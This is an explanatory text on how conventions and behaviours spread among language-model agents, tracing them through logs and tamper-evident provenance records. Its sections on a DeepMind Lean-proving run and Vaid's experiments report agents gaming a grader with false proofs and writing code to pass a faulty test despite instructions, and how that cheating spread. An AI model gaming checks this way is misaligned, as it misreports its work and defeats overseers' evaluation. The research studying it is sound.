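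Evidence of conformity on questions with a correct answer is mixed, and varies with the model and how researchers present the task. The usual test follows Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often repeated a group's obviously wrong judgement about the lengths of lines. Dolan describes a version by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models answered three visual tasks perfectly when alone but gave wrong answers after seeing a group do so. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), two Llama models followed the wrong majority in fewer than 1% of trials, and gpt-oss-120B did so only when the prompt named the experiment.

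Conformity also depends on whose answers a model sees. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed more to wrong answers from their own group than to those from an outside group. The prompts in the majority experiments mentioned "friends" or fellow AI agents, which may have increased conformity, although most of the other wordings tested produced much the same response curve.

Agents can conform even when they have the chance to argue. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents discussed a policy in their own words, and four in five had instructions to privately believe it was wrong. Conformity stayed between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents. However, the opponents were also instructed to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the experiment does not show that they would have conformed without that instruction.

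The teams studied by Shen and colleagues come closer to real work. Their agents had assigned goals, kept a record of earlier messages and could argue. Some dissented, but this often had no effect on the final proposal because the agents writing it could ignore them. Memory and argument did not stop these well-behaved agents from producing a bad joint result, which answers part of the objection. But the study did not measure whether agents gave up their own judgement because a majority disagreed, so it does not show that the majority force works the same way when agents have something to lose.

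## Norms whose starter is on record

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues planted 35 unyielding agents in a group and later removed them. The remaining agents had no memory of where their position came from, but the experimenters knew because they had planted the starters. In other cases, researchers have the full set of messages and can find the first agent to do something.

Identifying the agent that started a norm doesn't show whether the norm would have emerged without that agent. If another agent would have started the same norm ten minutes later, the first agent mostly explains the timing.

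### How many committed agents it takes

Ashery and colleagues began with populations that had already agreed on Q or M, where each agent's memory held only matches on that letter. They then introduced the starters, a committed minority that always played the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned once 95% of recent encounters were matches again, and for most models they allowed 30 population rounds for this. The critical mass is the smallest minority that succeeded. Smaller minorities left the population in a mixed state, because committed agents never switch letters.

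A rough calculation shows why a few extra committed agents matter so much. With six committed agents in a population of 24, an ordinary agent's next partner is committed 26% of the time. Before anyone has switched, about 12% of ordinary agents would remember the new letter from at least three of their last five partners. With three committed agents, that share is under 2%. Each agent that switches then shows the new letter to others, so the larger minority soon has ordinary agents spreading it too.

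How agents respond to such memories depends on the model and the letter. M, which usually won from a fresh start, took a larger minority to dislodge than Q did. The critical mass ranged from 2% for Llama 3 populations that had agreed on Q to 67% for Llama 2 populations that had agreed on M. The Llama 3 populations had 48 agents, so 2% is a single agent. In a population of 24, 67% is 16 agents, which is a majority. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters.

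The first agent to adopt a norm may not be the reason it spread. One agent converted 47 others to M, but Llama 3 populations had chosen M in all 40 runs from a fresh start. If someone had planted one M player in a Llama 3.1 population that had agreed on Q, the log would show that agent playing M first and the others following, although such populations moved to M even without a planted agent.

A change from M to Q, however, needs the planted group, because agents that remember only matches on M almost never try Q. It may not need any particular member of the group. If the group is one agent larger than the critical mass, the population would still have switched if any one member had been missing.

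Committed agents are easy to recognise in a log because they keep playing the same letter after repeated failures. Ordinary Llama 3.1 agents, by contrast, nearly always switched letters after a first failure. An investigator looking for a planted starter should therefore check which agents persisted after failing, rather than which acted first.

Bin Tareaf ran a similar test on the twelve openly available models in his benchmark, with minorities of 10% to 40% in populations of 24. He recorded the smallest minority that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

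| Smallest successful minority | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 14B |
| 30% | Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 4B |
| 40% | Qwen3 14B, Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-3 mini |
| None up to 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |
| No convention formed | Qwen1.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Not tested | R1-Distill 7B |

In a 2018 experiment with human groups, Centola and colleagues found that the change happened when the committed minority reached 21% to 25%. None of the seven estimates for language models falls in that range, though the two lowest, at 20%, may miss it only because of rounding. Since 20% of 24 agents is 4.8, the minority presumably had four or five members, and five would be 20.8%. The other five models clearly needed a larger minority than people did. Model size doesn't explain the order, since Qwen3 14B needed a minority twice as large as Qwen3 32B did, and larger than the two smaller Qwen3 models did.

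Bin Tareaf also follows one run of Qwen3 32B in detail. Six committed agents, a quarter of the population, got all the others to adopt their name in 162 encounters, or about 13 per agent. Each mismatch with a committed agent gave an ordinary agent a reason to change. He presents the run as an illustration and chose it because it converged. Six agents were also more than this model's critical mass, so they were expected to succeed.

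### Names with a known coiner

The committed agents promoted names that the experimenters had supplied, but in more open-ended settings, agents coin their own. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), Baronchelli and Henry Price followed coined names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network.

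In a blog post from September 2026, Baronchelli described two expressions that spread among agents in Emergence World, an experiment with eight small populations of agents. In one world, "cold hands" became the agents' term for independent reviewers. In another, agents wrote "the ledger remembers" to mean that an agent's earlier conduct would be held against it. In each case one agent introduced the expression, others took it up, and soon they were using it without explanation. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

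In all three settings, agents coined many names, but few became shared. The names that failed had coiners too, so, as with "dov" and "kip", having a coiner can't explain why a name succeeded.

Baronchelli also found that agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and that adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often. Most of the names that spread through a whole town within hours were for tools and proposals.

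The pattern around the coiner has at least two explanations. Agents close to the coiner see the name more often, so they have more chances to copy it. They may also need a name more because they are dealing with the same tool or proposal. These explanations were also hard to separate on the German wiki, where agents that wrote on the same page often had the same task. An experimenter would have to show the name to some agents and withhold it from others with the same work to separate exposure from need.

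The advantage of short names is evidence of selection, because under neutral drift a name's length would not affect its chances of catching on. However, short names might belong to things that agents mention more often, in which case length itself would not be the cause. If length does help, the coiner deserves some credit for choosing a short name, though any other agent could have chosen one too.

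The need for a name recurs more reliably than any particular name. When one town tried to write outside its simulation, a burst of naming followed, which suggests that a new activity can create a need for names, and that many agents could have met that need. In follow-up experiments, agents introduced labels even for objects with no distinguishing features, but independent populations settled on different labels. Without the agent that coined "cold hands", its world might well have ended up with some expression for independent reviewers, but probably a different one.

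This will not hold for every name. Nothing about a featureless object suggests a name, whereas "R4" is an obvious label for the fourth round of a task. The more a name describes its object, the more likely it is that a second agent would have come up with it.

The model an agent runs on also affects whether the group adopts the name it proposes. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models handle new Korean words, used groups of four agents, each running on a different model. When none of the models knew the word, the groups settled on a shared name of their own in 31 of 32 sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of those names, while equal shares would have given them about 15. The first speaker's name won in eight sessions, about the quarter expected by chance, so speaking first gave no evident advantage.

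An investigator with these logs could trace most of the names to two models. But groups made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 5, which seldom supplied the winning name in mixed groups, still formed a shared name in 96% of sessions, and groups of Solar Pro 4, the fourth model, did so in 79%. The two models proposed names first, but most groups would have settled on a name without them.

### Words that spread on Moltbook

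A word can spread from a known coiner without its users agreeing on what it means. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this on Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. One of the site's best-known words is "crustafarian", a follower of a religious movement that agents founded there. The word spread to over 80 communities on the site, but the more than 521 agents who took it up were a small fraction of the more than 170,000 registered.

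The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words around it, then measured how far that representation moved from one week to the next. A word that keeps appearing near the same words hardly moves. Over eight weeks, the average movement was 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit, a discussion site for people. The words closest in meaning to a given word also changed more on Moltbook.

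Lin and colleagues then tested whether, among the words that moved most, a large movement in one week tended to precede a large one in the next. The average correlation was about 0.17 on Moltbook and 0.31 on Reddit. They attribute the difference to people carrying what they have learned about a word into later conversations. Moltbook conversations don't change the underlying models, so agents generate the word afresh each time from the same training.

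A community might also have unsettled meanings simply because it is young. To check this, the researchers looked at the first eight weeks of a recently founded Reddit community. They report that its correlation was statistically significant, unlike Moltbook's, and conclude that youth alone does not explain the gap. But the Reddit correlation was weak, at only 0.08, and lower than Moltbook's, so youth remains a plausible explanation on this measure.

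The results are also averages across nearly 7,000 tracked words, most of them presumably ordinary English, so they do not show whether the meaning of "crustafarian" changed.

A name works as a convention only if agents use it for the same thing. Searching the logs for a name's coiner would find the first agent to write it, but later agents may have given the word its current meaning, or several meanings. The way agents use it could therefore have many origins even if one agent coined it.

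### The agent that found a flaw in the grader

In a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026, the norm's starter spread a way of cheating. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could share work through a public board, direct messages and a library of accepted solutions (Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that any attempt would earn no credit.

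The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. The agent prover-theta then discovered that the grader would accept certain files that did not prove the conjectures. Over the next 27 minutes, the grader accepted false solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

Prover-theta's trick spread through the library without prover-theta having to persuade anyone. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system automatically put every accepted file there. Agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. Some later passed it on in messages.

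The log of such a run differs from that of a naming game. It contains a clear first use of the trick, and later uses can be traced back to the library or to a message from another agent. No competing version circulated, so there was no contest like the one between "dov" and "kip".

Yet cheating never became a norm of the whole group. Clark gives the breakdown:

| Agents' response to the flaw | Share |
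|---|---|
| Used it | 9% |
| Held back at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and protested | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

The false solutions covered the whole problem list because each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted an answer, so a few fast agents could finish the list while most others were still working on honest proofs. Anyone looking only at the solved problems would greatly overestimate how many agents had adopted the practice.

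Some of the agents that held back at first changed their minds after seeing the grader accept false proofs. One concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. Others saw that honest work was pointless if another agent could close the problem first by cheating. For these agents, the grader's acceptance and the shrinking list of open problems mattered at least as much as prover-theta's example.

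It is less clear who started the protest. The agent prover-beta examined the library, wrote privately to three others and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Several agents demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats, and some suggested repairs to the grader. Some of them may have acted after reading another agent's warning, but at least part of the protest seems to have started independently with more than one agent. It had little effect. Nobody was monitoring the feedback channel during the run, and the agents could not remove false proofs from the library.

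The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs, which is the best evidence that it did not depend on prover-theta. All 100 agents ran on the same model, faced the same grader and could gain from the same flaw. Without prover-theta, another agent would probably have discovered the flaw, though perhaps later, leaving time for more genuine proofs.

### How likely a second starter is

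An experiment can estimate how often agents start cheating when they have no one to copy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Teams shared a record of earlier submissions, which was empty in the first round.

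In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when they had nothing to copy. Their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid removed that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated. In another experiment, with teams of 256 and an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated.

If each of N agents has the same independent chance p of starting, the chance that at least one will do so is

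1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies this to Vaid's three rates.

| Chance that one agent starts | At least one starter among 4 | Among 16 | Among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 79% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 6% (4 of 68) | 22% | 62% | 99.8% |
| 1.3% (2 of 159) | 5% | 18% | 72% |

In a large group, a starter is likely even if almost every agent would behave well alone. Removing one agent barely lowers the chance of a starter, which at the lowest rate falls from 71.8% with 100 agents to 71.4% with 99. The table is only a guide, because the lower two rates are based on only a handful of cases and agents are not fully independent. If some problems tempt nearly every agent and others tempt none, the cheats will cluster and more groups will have no starter.

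The rates also vary greatly by model. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when Vaid showed it a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A group of such agents might never produce a starter, and might not follow one that somebody planted.

Among the models that did cheat, seeing one example was often enough to prompt it. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Acceptance was important, but cheating also spread after rejection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an example both gives permission and demonstrates a method, and a rejected cheat still demonstrates the method.

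Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before any cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. The library in the DeepMind case contained only accepted files, which may be one reason the protest there changed so little.

The agent that starts a norm can be responding to others. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, although none had seen a cheat. None cheated when the record was empty. Prover-theta came across the flaw it exploited while working around a grader fault that had blocked one of its submissions. In both cases, a log that began with the first cheat would omit the events that led to it.

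Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Another 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to choose. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest, so the behaviour passed between neighbours.

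But the planted agent had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents that were free to choose. Even if all six copied it at once, most of the first 11% to cheat had not seen its code. They must have started cheating on their own or copied some other agent that had. A log of the network would list the planted agent among the first cheats, and an investigator who knew about the planting could easily assume that it had led all the others to cheat.

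## Following a norm backwards through the record

An investigator can start from the last entries in a log and ask where each agent got its behaviour, instead of looking for the first agent to behave that way. The answer is clearest under pure copying, where every listener adopts the name it hears, so each adopted name has exactly one source.

### Tracing fifteen copying events

Five agents, A to E, each start with a different name that begins with the agent's letter. Suppose chance produces the log below. A line of descent is the path by which a name reached an agent, traced back from listener to speaker. The last column, read from the bottom up, shows which agents the lines run through.

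| Event | Speaker to listener | A | B | C | D | E | On a line of descent just before the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | ale | bex | cog | dap | elm | – |
| 1 | A to B | ale | ale | cog | dap | elm | D |
| 2 | D to C | ale | ale | dap | dap | elm | D |
| 3 | B to D | ale | ale | dap | ale | elm | C |
| 4 | E to A | elm | ale | dap | ale | elm | C |
| 5 | B to E | elm | ale | dap | ale | ale | C |
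| 6 | C to A | dap | ale | dap | ale | ale | C |
| 7 | A to E | dap | ale | dap | ale | dap | A |
| 8 | B to A | ale | ale | dap | ale | dap | E |
| 9 | E to D | ale | ale | dap | dap | dap | E |
| 10 | D to B | ale | dap | dap | dap | dap | D, E |
| 11 | A to C | ale | dap | ale | dap | dap | D, E |
| 12 | E to A | dap | dap | ale | dap | dap | D, E |
| 13 | C to B | dap | ale | ale | dap | dap | A, D, E |
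| 14 | D to C | dap | ale | dap | dap | dap | A, D, E |
| 15 | A to B | dap | dap | dap | dap | dap | A, C, D, E |

After event 15 there are five lines, one for each agent. B took its name from A at event 15, so B's line joins A's and four remain. C's line joins D's at event 14, and A's joins E's at event 12. At event 9 the last two lines meet in E. *Ergodicity of the voter model with dynamic anti-voter bonds* (2026) notes that lines that have met share all their earlier history. From E the single line runs back to A, then C, and finally D, which held "dap" at the start.

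Only seven of the fifteen events (2, 6, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 15) lie on these lines. Without the other eight, every agent would still have ended with "dap". Event 10, in which D passed "dap" to B, is one of those eight because B lost it at event 13.

All five final names trace back to D, but D passed "dap" on just once, to C, before losing it at event 3. Until event 6, C was the only agent using "dap", while "ale" had spread to three. D got "dap" back from E at event 9.

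### How far back the lines meet

Under pure copying, all the lines eventually meet if the log is long enough. Suppose that k lines remain, running through k different agents. The next event back joins two of them only if both its speaker and its listener are among those k agents. With N agents there are N(N − 1) possible ordered pairs, all equally likely in Tanaka's model, and k(k − 1) of them qualify. The chance of a meeting at any one step is therefore

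k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

and the average wait is one divided by that chance.

| Lines left, among five agents | Chance that two meet at the next event back | Average wait in events |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 |

The waits add up to 16. For any N, the sum simplifies because 1/(k(k − 1)) equals 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, so all the terms between the first and the last cancel. This leaves N(N − 1) × (1 − 1/N), or (N − 1)². For 24 agents that is 529 interactions, including 276 for the last two lines to merge.

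If every agent starts with its own name, the population takes the same time, on average, to agree. It has agreed by a given event if and only if all the lines traced back from that event have met by the start of the log. Because the pairings are random, they are statistically the same in either direction. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) illustrates this equivalence with eight agents on a ring. The two counts can still differ in a single run. The five agents took fifteen events to agree, but their lines met only seven events back.

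Agreement can come sooner if some agents share a name from the start. Suppose that A had also begun with "dap". With the same pairings, all five agents would have been using "dap" after event 6, but B, D and E would have got it from A, and A and C from D. The word would have had two first holders, and it would have been impossible to tell from the word alone which agent got it from which. When 24 agents are split evenly between two names, they agree after about 371 interactions on average, while their lines take 529 to meet.

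Probability theorists call pure copying the voter model, in which each member of a network adopts the opinion of a neighbour. They often study it backwards in time, because it is easier to trace who copied whom than to follow the changing opinions. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for the Voter Model on Complete Bipartite Graphs* (2020), for instance, uses this approach to turn a question about the time to consensus into one about when two random walkers first meet.

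Population geneticists do the same with genes. According to *Coalescent models for developmental biology and the spatio-temporal dynamics of growing tissues*, Kingman worked out the mathematics of these merging lines in 1982, and two other researchers published nearly identical approaches at about the same time. *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics* describes Kingman's coalescent as a process in which random pairs of lines merge one after another. When j lines are left, the average wait for the next merger is 2/(j(j − 1)). The average waits in the copying game are the same if one unit of time is N(N − 1)/2 interactions, or ten for five agents.

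### Why the ancestor is not a patient zero

Whether D matters depends on what an investigator holds fixed. If the pairings stay the same and D starts with "dot", all five agents end with "dot", whereas a different first name for any other agent would not have changed the outcome. Amir, Angel and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical noise sensitivity for the voter model*, therefore describe the ancestor as a randomly selected dictator.

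If chance redraws the pairings, D loses this special role. The rules treat all agents alike, so in a long run each has a 1/N chance of being the ancestor, which is 20% here. Even one different pairing can change the outcome. If B had spoken to A in event 6 instead of C, "ale" would have won by event 11.

Amir and colleagues calculated how sensitive the ancestor is to such changes. If chance redraws a share ε of the copying events in a long run and leaves the rest alone, the ancestor stays the same with probability

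1 / (1 + (N − 1)ε)

With 24 agents, redrawing 5% of the events keeps the same ancestor only 47% of the time. Redrawing all of them keeps the same ancestor 1/24 of the time, the same as picking an agent at random. Redrawing 5% of the agents' first names changes the outcome at most 5% of the time, because it matters only if the ancestor's name is redrawn.

Every population that copies in this way for long enough has an ancestor, so the existence of one is not evidence that an agent was more persuasive or better placed than the others. "Dap" won because of the order of the pairings, which no single agent controlled. An experimenter replaying a real run must also choose whether to keep the chance events fixed or redraw them, and that choice can determine whether the ancestor seems important.

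An agent can still become the ancestor because of its position in the network. Amir and colleagues give the example of a star-shaped network, in which every other agent is connected only to a central hub. If all agents copy a random neighbour equally often, a line traced back alternates between the hub and the outer agents. It spends half its time at the hub, so the hub is the ancestor in about half of all long runs, however many agents there are. Redrawing the events would then show that the hub has a real advantage.

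### Ancestry when agents have memory

In the experiment by Ashery and colleagues, each of the 24 agents chose a letter based on its memory of up to five encounters, rather than by copying a single message. The memory included both the agent's own letter and its partner's from each encounter. A choice could therefore have up to ten earlier choices as its immediate parents, and each of those had parents too.

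Tracing such a choice back produces a growing set of agents instead of a narrowing one. Suppose that k agents already belong to its ancestry. The next encounter back adds another agent if it pairs one of the k with one of the rest, which happens with probability 2k(N − k)/(N(N − 1)). An agent that has joined never leaves, because its earlier choices keep feeding into its later ones. Starting from a single agent, the average number of encounters before all N belong is

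(N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))

For 24 agents, this comes to about 86 encounters. In a run of 360 encounters, the ancestry of one agent's final choice would typically include all of the first 270 or so. Under pure copying, that ancestry would be a single path.

This ancestry contains everything that could have influenced the choice, including much that made no difference. For example, if an agent remembers five matches on M, all five are parents of its choice to play M again, but it would almost certainly have made the same choice without any one of them.

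In Tanaka's model, the influence of each past message on a choice can be calculated. With α at 0.5, the latest message accounts for 50% of an agent's current probabilities, the one before it for 25%, and the fifth most recent for about 3%. Choosing a name from these probabilities gives the same odds as picking one past message at random, using those percentages as weights, and repeating it. An investigator could therefore draw one past message for each choice in this way and trace a single line back, but a second draw from the same log might lead to a different ancestor. Language models are harder to trace because their response can depend on a combination of encounters. Llama 3.1's preference for M came mainly from agents that had failed twice, and that preference cannot be divided between the two failures.

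Usernames on the German wiki are hard to trace for a related reason. De Marzo and colleagues found that 94% of the pieces in the agents' usernames had appeared in an earlier name, so nearly every piece could have been copied. If six of the latest 30 names contained "Scout", a newcomer that used "Scout" could have copied any of the six, or none of them. Tracing back through several such names multiplies the possible paths without identifying the real one.

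### Norms that need several sources

Some behaviour has several immediate sources because one example is not enough to spread it. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion complex if a person needs contact with at least two different sources before adopting it. A rumour about a football score needs only one. An unproven technology or a risky protest may need more, because people doubt a claim that comes from one person or because joining is safer once others have joined.

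A complex contagion does not spread through repeated contact with a single carrier, however many contacts there are. A disease with a 10% chance of passing at each contact, by comparison, has a 65% chance of infecting someone over ten contacts, even if the carrier is the same person every time.

If every agent needs two sources before it adopts a norm, a lone starter cannot convert anyone. The norm must therefore have at least two starters, and a search for a single one will give an incomplete answer. The trace also branches as it goes back, because each adopter has two parents (the sources it adopted from), up to four grandparents and up to eight great-grandparents, though some of these may be the same agent. When an agent has seen exactly two sources, both were necessary for it to adopt at that moment, unlike the five matches on M.

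The naming-game agents do not fit this definition neatly. Their prompt described a game with one continuing partner, so they could not distinguish three encounters with one committed agent from encounters with three different ones. They needed repeated exposure to abandon an established letter, but the exposure did not have to come from several sources. In the majority experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, by contrast, each agent saw a list of others' opinions, and models with a strong majority force rarely followed a lone dissenter. An investigator therefore needs to know what the agents could know about their sources, as well as how many messages they received.

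### Finding a source without a log

Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, also studied how to find the source of a rumour when nobody recorded its spread. In their model, the rumour starts with one person and passes between neighbours, and nobody who hears it forgets it. The investigator knows the network and who has heard the rumour by a certain moment, but not when anyone heard it. Their main results apply to trees, which are networks without loops.

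Their method counts the orders in which the rumour could have spread from each candidate. Suppose agent 2 is connected to agents 1, 3 and 4, and all four have heard the rumour. If it began with agent 2, the others could have heard it in any of six orders. If it began with agent 1, agent 2 must have been next, which leaves two orders. Starting from agent 3 or agent 4 also leaves two orders each. All these orders are equally likely if the network is a regular tree, where every agent has the same number of neighbours, and all connections are equally fast. Agent 2 is then the best guess, with a 6 in 12 chance of being right.

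Even the best method often fails on larger networks. As the rumour spreads along a line of people, the chance of identifying the source falls towards zero. On a tree where each person has three neighbours, the chance settles at 25%. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, later proved that having more neighbours raises this to at most about 31%. When the method picks the wrong person, it is usually someone who heard the rumour early. On trees that grow faster than a line but slower than exponentially, the chance of success approaches 100%.

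Several of the assumptions fail for the five agents. They started with five competing names, not with one rumour among agents that had heard nothing. They also forgot names. After event 8, only C and E were using "dap", so a search limited to its current users would have excluded D. Zhan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Source Detection in Complex Networks*, warn about this mistake for diseases from which people recover. After event 15, everyone held "dap" and any agent could have met any other. The final state therefore does not distinguish between the candidates, and an investigator without the log would have a 20% chance of guessing right.

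Methods in this field commonly assume a single source. *Addressing overlapping communities in multiple-source detection* (2025) describes methods that look for several sources by dividing the network into clusters and searching each one separately. A population in which every agent meets every other agent has no such clusters. Dividing the network also wouldn't help with a word like "R4", which many agents could have invented independently.

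A provenance log would give an investigator much more information than source detection methods assume. Zhan and colleagues give the example of three nodes in a row with a monitor on the middle one. If the monitor records only when the infection arrived, nobody can tell which end it came from, however accurate the clock. A record of the sender would show which end it was. Source detection is therefore most useful where logs are missing, for instance if agents brought a word to the wiki from a site that kept no records.

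### The man called Patient Zero

Gaétan Dugas, a Canadian flight attendant, became wrongly known as the "Patient Zero" of the North American AIDS epidemic. Investigators at the US Centers for Disease Control had linked 40 men with AIDS in ten cities through sexual contact and placed Dugas near the centre of their diagram. They labelled him with the letter O because he lived outside California, and others misread it as a zero. MPR News' *HIV research clears name of 'Patient Zero,' Gaetan Dugas* (2016) recounts how Randy Shilts's best-selling book *And the Band Played On* made him famous under that name. Media coverage of the book strongly implied that he had started the epidemic, although the investigators had repeatedly said that he probably had not.

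*1970s and 'Patient 0' HIV-1 genomes illuminate early HIV/AIDS history* (Worobey, Watts and colleagues, 2016) compared the virus from his blood with eight genomes from 1978 and 1979. His was a typical American strain of the time and was not near the root of the virus's family tree. The virus had reached New York from the Caribbean in about 1971.

The researchers traced the virus's lines of descent with models based on the coalescent. They did not need a record of who infected whom, because the virus mutates as it spreads and different lines carry different mutations. Exact copies of a name such as "dap" have no such differences, so their descent is much harder to trace without a log of the copying.

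Worobey and colleagues also explain why Dugas looked so central. He gave investigators the names of nearly 10% of his sexual partners over several years, while many other patients could name only a handful. An agent with unusually complete records could look central to a norm for the same reason.

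## What a tamper-evident provenance log records and proves

The log of fifteen copying events recorded only who spoke to whom and which name each agent held. That was enough to trace "dap" back to D. Language-model agents need a fuller log, because their choices can depend on anything in the text they received. The log also needs protection against later changes if people who do not trust its keeper are to believe it.

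### A sample entry

Suppose several agents share a page of answers to a task with numbered rounds. An agent called a-31 adds its answer for the fourth round and labels it "#4". The log entry might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 1,204, at 14:02:11 |
| Agent and model version | a-31, running version 12 of its model |
| Prompt | "Add your answer to the shared page" |
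| Items in view | Version 17 of the page, which uses "#3" twice and "R3" once; the latest 20 edits to other pages |
| Retrieved from memory | Note 88: "Number the rounds with #" |
| Output | Version 18 of the page, with the new line "#4: 7.2%" |
| Memory written | Note 93: "The answer page uses # for rounds", drawn from page version 17 and note 88 |
| Previous entry | A short code calculated from entry 1,203 |

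*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a working recorder of this kind. Its entries cover the action the model proposed, any automatic checks and human approval, what ran, and what changed. They also list the sources behind the action, the software versions, and any other agent that requested the action. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

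A log for tracing norms has to list everything the agent had in view, including text it didn't obviously use. The 20 edits to other pages might look irrelevant to a-31's task, but a-31 could have picked up "#" from one of them.

### Links between entries

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a vocabulary for linking such records. It distinguishes entities, which are pieces of data, from activities, which are things that happen to data. An agent, in PROV's sense, is a person or program responsible for an activity. The sample entry would produce these links:

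- The writing step *used* page version 17, the 20 recent edits and note 88.
- Page version 18 *was generated by* the writing step.
- Note 93 *was derived from* page version 17 and note 88.
- The writing step *was associated with* a-31.

PROV dates from 2013 and has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In this extension, an AI agent is one kind of PROV agent, each call to a model is an activity, and prompts and responses are entities. The record of a call also identifies the model, its provider and settings such as the degree of randomness.

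The extension is meant for any workflow that involves AI agents. Souza and colleagues' test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps choose the settings for each layer. Each decision feeds into the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the print. A user who sees a surprising decision at layer 2 can follow the links back to the prompt, the response and the sensor readings, or forward to the layers it affected. They demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection to the sensors was still under development.

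The same searches work for a norm. Searching back from "#4" leads to page version 17 and note 88, and then to their sources. Searching forward from an early use of "#" finds every later page and note with a recorded link to it.

Tracing often fails at an agent's memory. Note 88 helps an investigator only if the log also records where the note came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, recommends storing every memory with its source, time, author and supporting evidence, and a history of how the agent transformed and revised it.

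Existing memory systems vary in how much of this they keep. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Hindsight links each stored fact to its source and Supermemory keeps the original passage. Mastra overwrites its observations when it condenses them and keeps no provenance afterwards. Agent Zero's own system adds new memories without overwriting old ones, and stores raw sources separately from conclusions. *MoM* (2026) also keeps a ledger of sources beneath the memory's current contents. If a-31's memory worked like Mastra's, it might still contain note 88 but no record of the pages the note came from.

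### How a chain of digests exposes an edit

The short code in the last row of the sample entry is a digest, which a hash function calculates from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same digest, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find two texts that have the same digest.

In a hash chain, each digest depends on the current entry and on the digest before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write this as

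C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>)

where X<sub>i</sub> is the new entry, C<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous digest, ‖ joins the two and H is the hash function.

A toy hash function replaces each letter in an entry with its position in the alphabet, adds the numbers, adds seven times the previous digest, and keeps the last two digits. In the first game of the four-agent naming game, A said "kip" to B. There is no previous digest, so this entry's digest is 1 + 2 + 36 = 39. In the second, C said "dov" to D, which gives 48 + 7 × 39 = 321, so the digest is 21.

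Now suppose that someone wants A to look like the first user of "dov" and changes the word in entry 1.

| Entry | Original content | Original digest | Digest after the edit, if the forger recalculates them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B, "kip" | 39 | 44 |
| 2 | C to D, "dov" | 21 | 56 |
| 3 | C to A, "dov" | 92 | 37 |
| 4 | D to B, "dov" | 91 | 06 |
| 5 | A to B, "dov" | 81 | 86 |

If the forger changes only entry 1, anyone who checks the log will calculate 44 for it and find that entry 2 still carries 39. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate every later digest, which changes the last one from 81 to 86. Anyone who wrote down 81 beforehand will know that the log has changed. The chain also reveals reordering, since swapping entries 2 and 3 would change their digests to 18 and 74.

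The toy function has only 100 possible digests, so a forger could easily find an edit that left the last digest at 81. SHA-256, the function Agent Flight Recorder uses, has 2<sup>256</sup> possible digests.

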